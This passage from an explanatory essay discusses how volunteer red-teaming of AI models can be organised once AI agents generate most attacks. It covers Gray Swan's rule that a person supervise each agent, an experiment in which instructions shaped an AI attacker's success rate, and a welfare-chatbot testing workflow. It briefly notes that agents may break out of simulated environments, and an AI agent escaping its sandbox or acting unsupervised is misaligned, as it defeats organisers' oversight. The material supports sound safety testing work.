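Kahn reports that Gray Swan requires a person to direct each AI agent under test in its Arena. Anyone who ignores an agent that does things it shouldn't is barred from that contest and later ones. The rule's main purpose seems to be safety, since Gray Swan also watches for agents that break out of their simulated environments. The rule also keeps any one person from flooding the contest with submissions, because one person can properly supervise only a few agents.

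Gray Swan can enforce this rule because the agents run on its own platform. A project that receives reports by email can't tell whether a person was watching the agent. It could instead make the named sender responsible for accuracy, as GitHub does, and ask the sender two questions about the report before a senior reviewer opens it. An AI system can answer these questions too, but they make it more work to send many reports, because someone who sends 500 has to keep track of 500 conversations.

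A sensible approach for most volunteer projects is to require repeatable steps in each report, rerun them automatically, and limit each newcomer to two or three unanswered reports. If the queue still grows, the organiser should pause submissions before reviewers start to quit.

### What people add when agents do the testing

Software already does much of the testing reported in research, including most of the red-teaming that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. A company can run thousands of these tests on its own model overnight, so volunteers who do the same kind of testing by hand add little.

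When AI writes the attacks, people still choose what to look for. Feffer and colleagues rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for human testers into 45 versions, which named different harms with different degrees of precision. They gave every version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. It also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included a definition of harm.

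More successful attacks do not necessarily make a better test, since an attacker may do well by repeatedly exploiting one easy failure. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether human testers would have found different problems. But it does support Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that whoever writes the instructions limits what the test can find. If the tested company writes all the instructions, its agents may search thoroughly for the wrong problems.

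Volunteers can help most with this choice when they know something the company doesn't. For example, Singapore's 2026 exercise found a weakness in Khmer. An agent can write Khmer, but somebody first has to think of trying it. Local people also know which insults hurt and which official forms confuse applicants. An AI system may be able to supply much of this knowledge too, and probably more each year, so organisers should test whether people are still adding anything.

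To test whether volunteers help AI agents find more failures, organizers can randomly assign half of a round's subjects to agents working alone and the other half to agents with instructions written by volunteers. Reviewers who don't know which half a finding came from then count the distinct, serious failures in each. If the volunteers' half does no better over several rounds, their time would be more useful elsewhere, perhaps in judging the results.

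Judging harm is harder to hand over to an AI, because people disagree about it for good reasons. A blunt answer about medication might help a nurse and endanger a teenager. An AI judge can apply a rule consistently, but the people who live with the consequences should have a say in the rule. When volunteers disagree, their reasons may be worth publishing alongside the score.

Google has similarly shifted its rewards towards the kinds of flaws that are harder for AI tools to find. SecurityWeek reports that individual payments may fall, but that Google expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Any list of such flaws will go out of date quickly, so an organiser who copies this approach should review the list before every round.

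Volunteers can be independent of the tested company even if AI systems are better at finding failures. They can examine a failure the company would prefer to ignore, and publish it if the terms allow. They lose some of this independence if they rely on the company's own model to plan attacks and judge answers, because that model may share the weaknesses they are looking for. Using another company's model, or a downloadable one, for at least part of the work reduces this risk.

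People and agents can share the work in a round of testing. Suppose volunteers want to test a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits. Six people who have claimed benefits spend an evening listing the mistakes that would cost a claimant money. An agent turns their list into 2,000 questions, and software repeats any conversation that looks wrong and drops the failures that don't recur. If 60 failures remain, two volunteers can each judge all of them in five hours, spending five minutes on each. They then spend another hour on the cases where they disagree.
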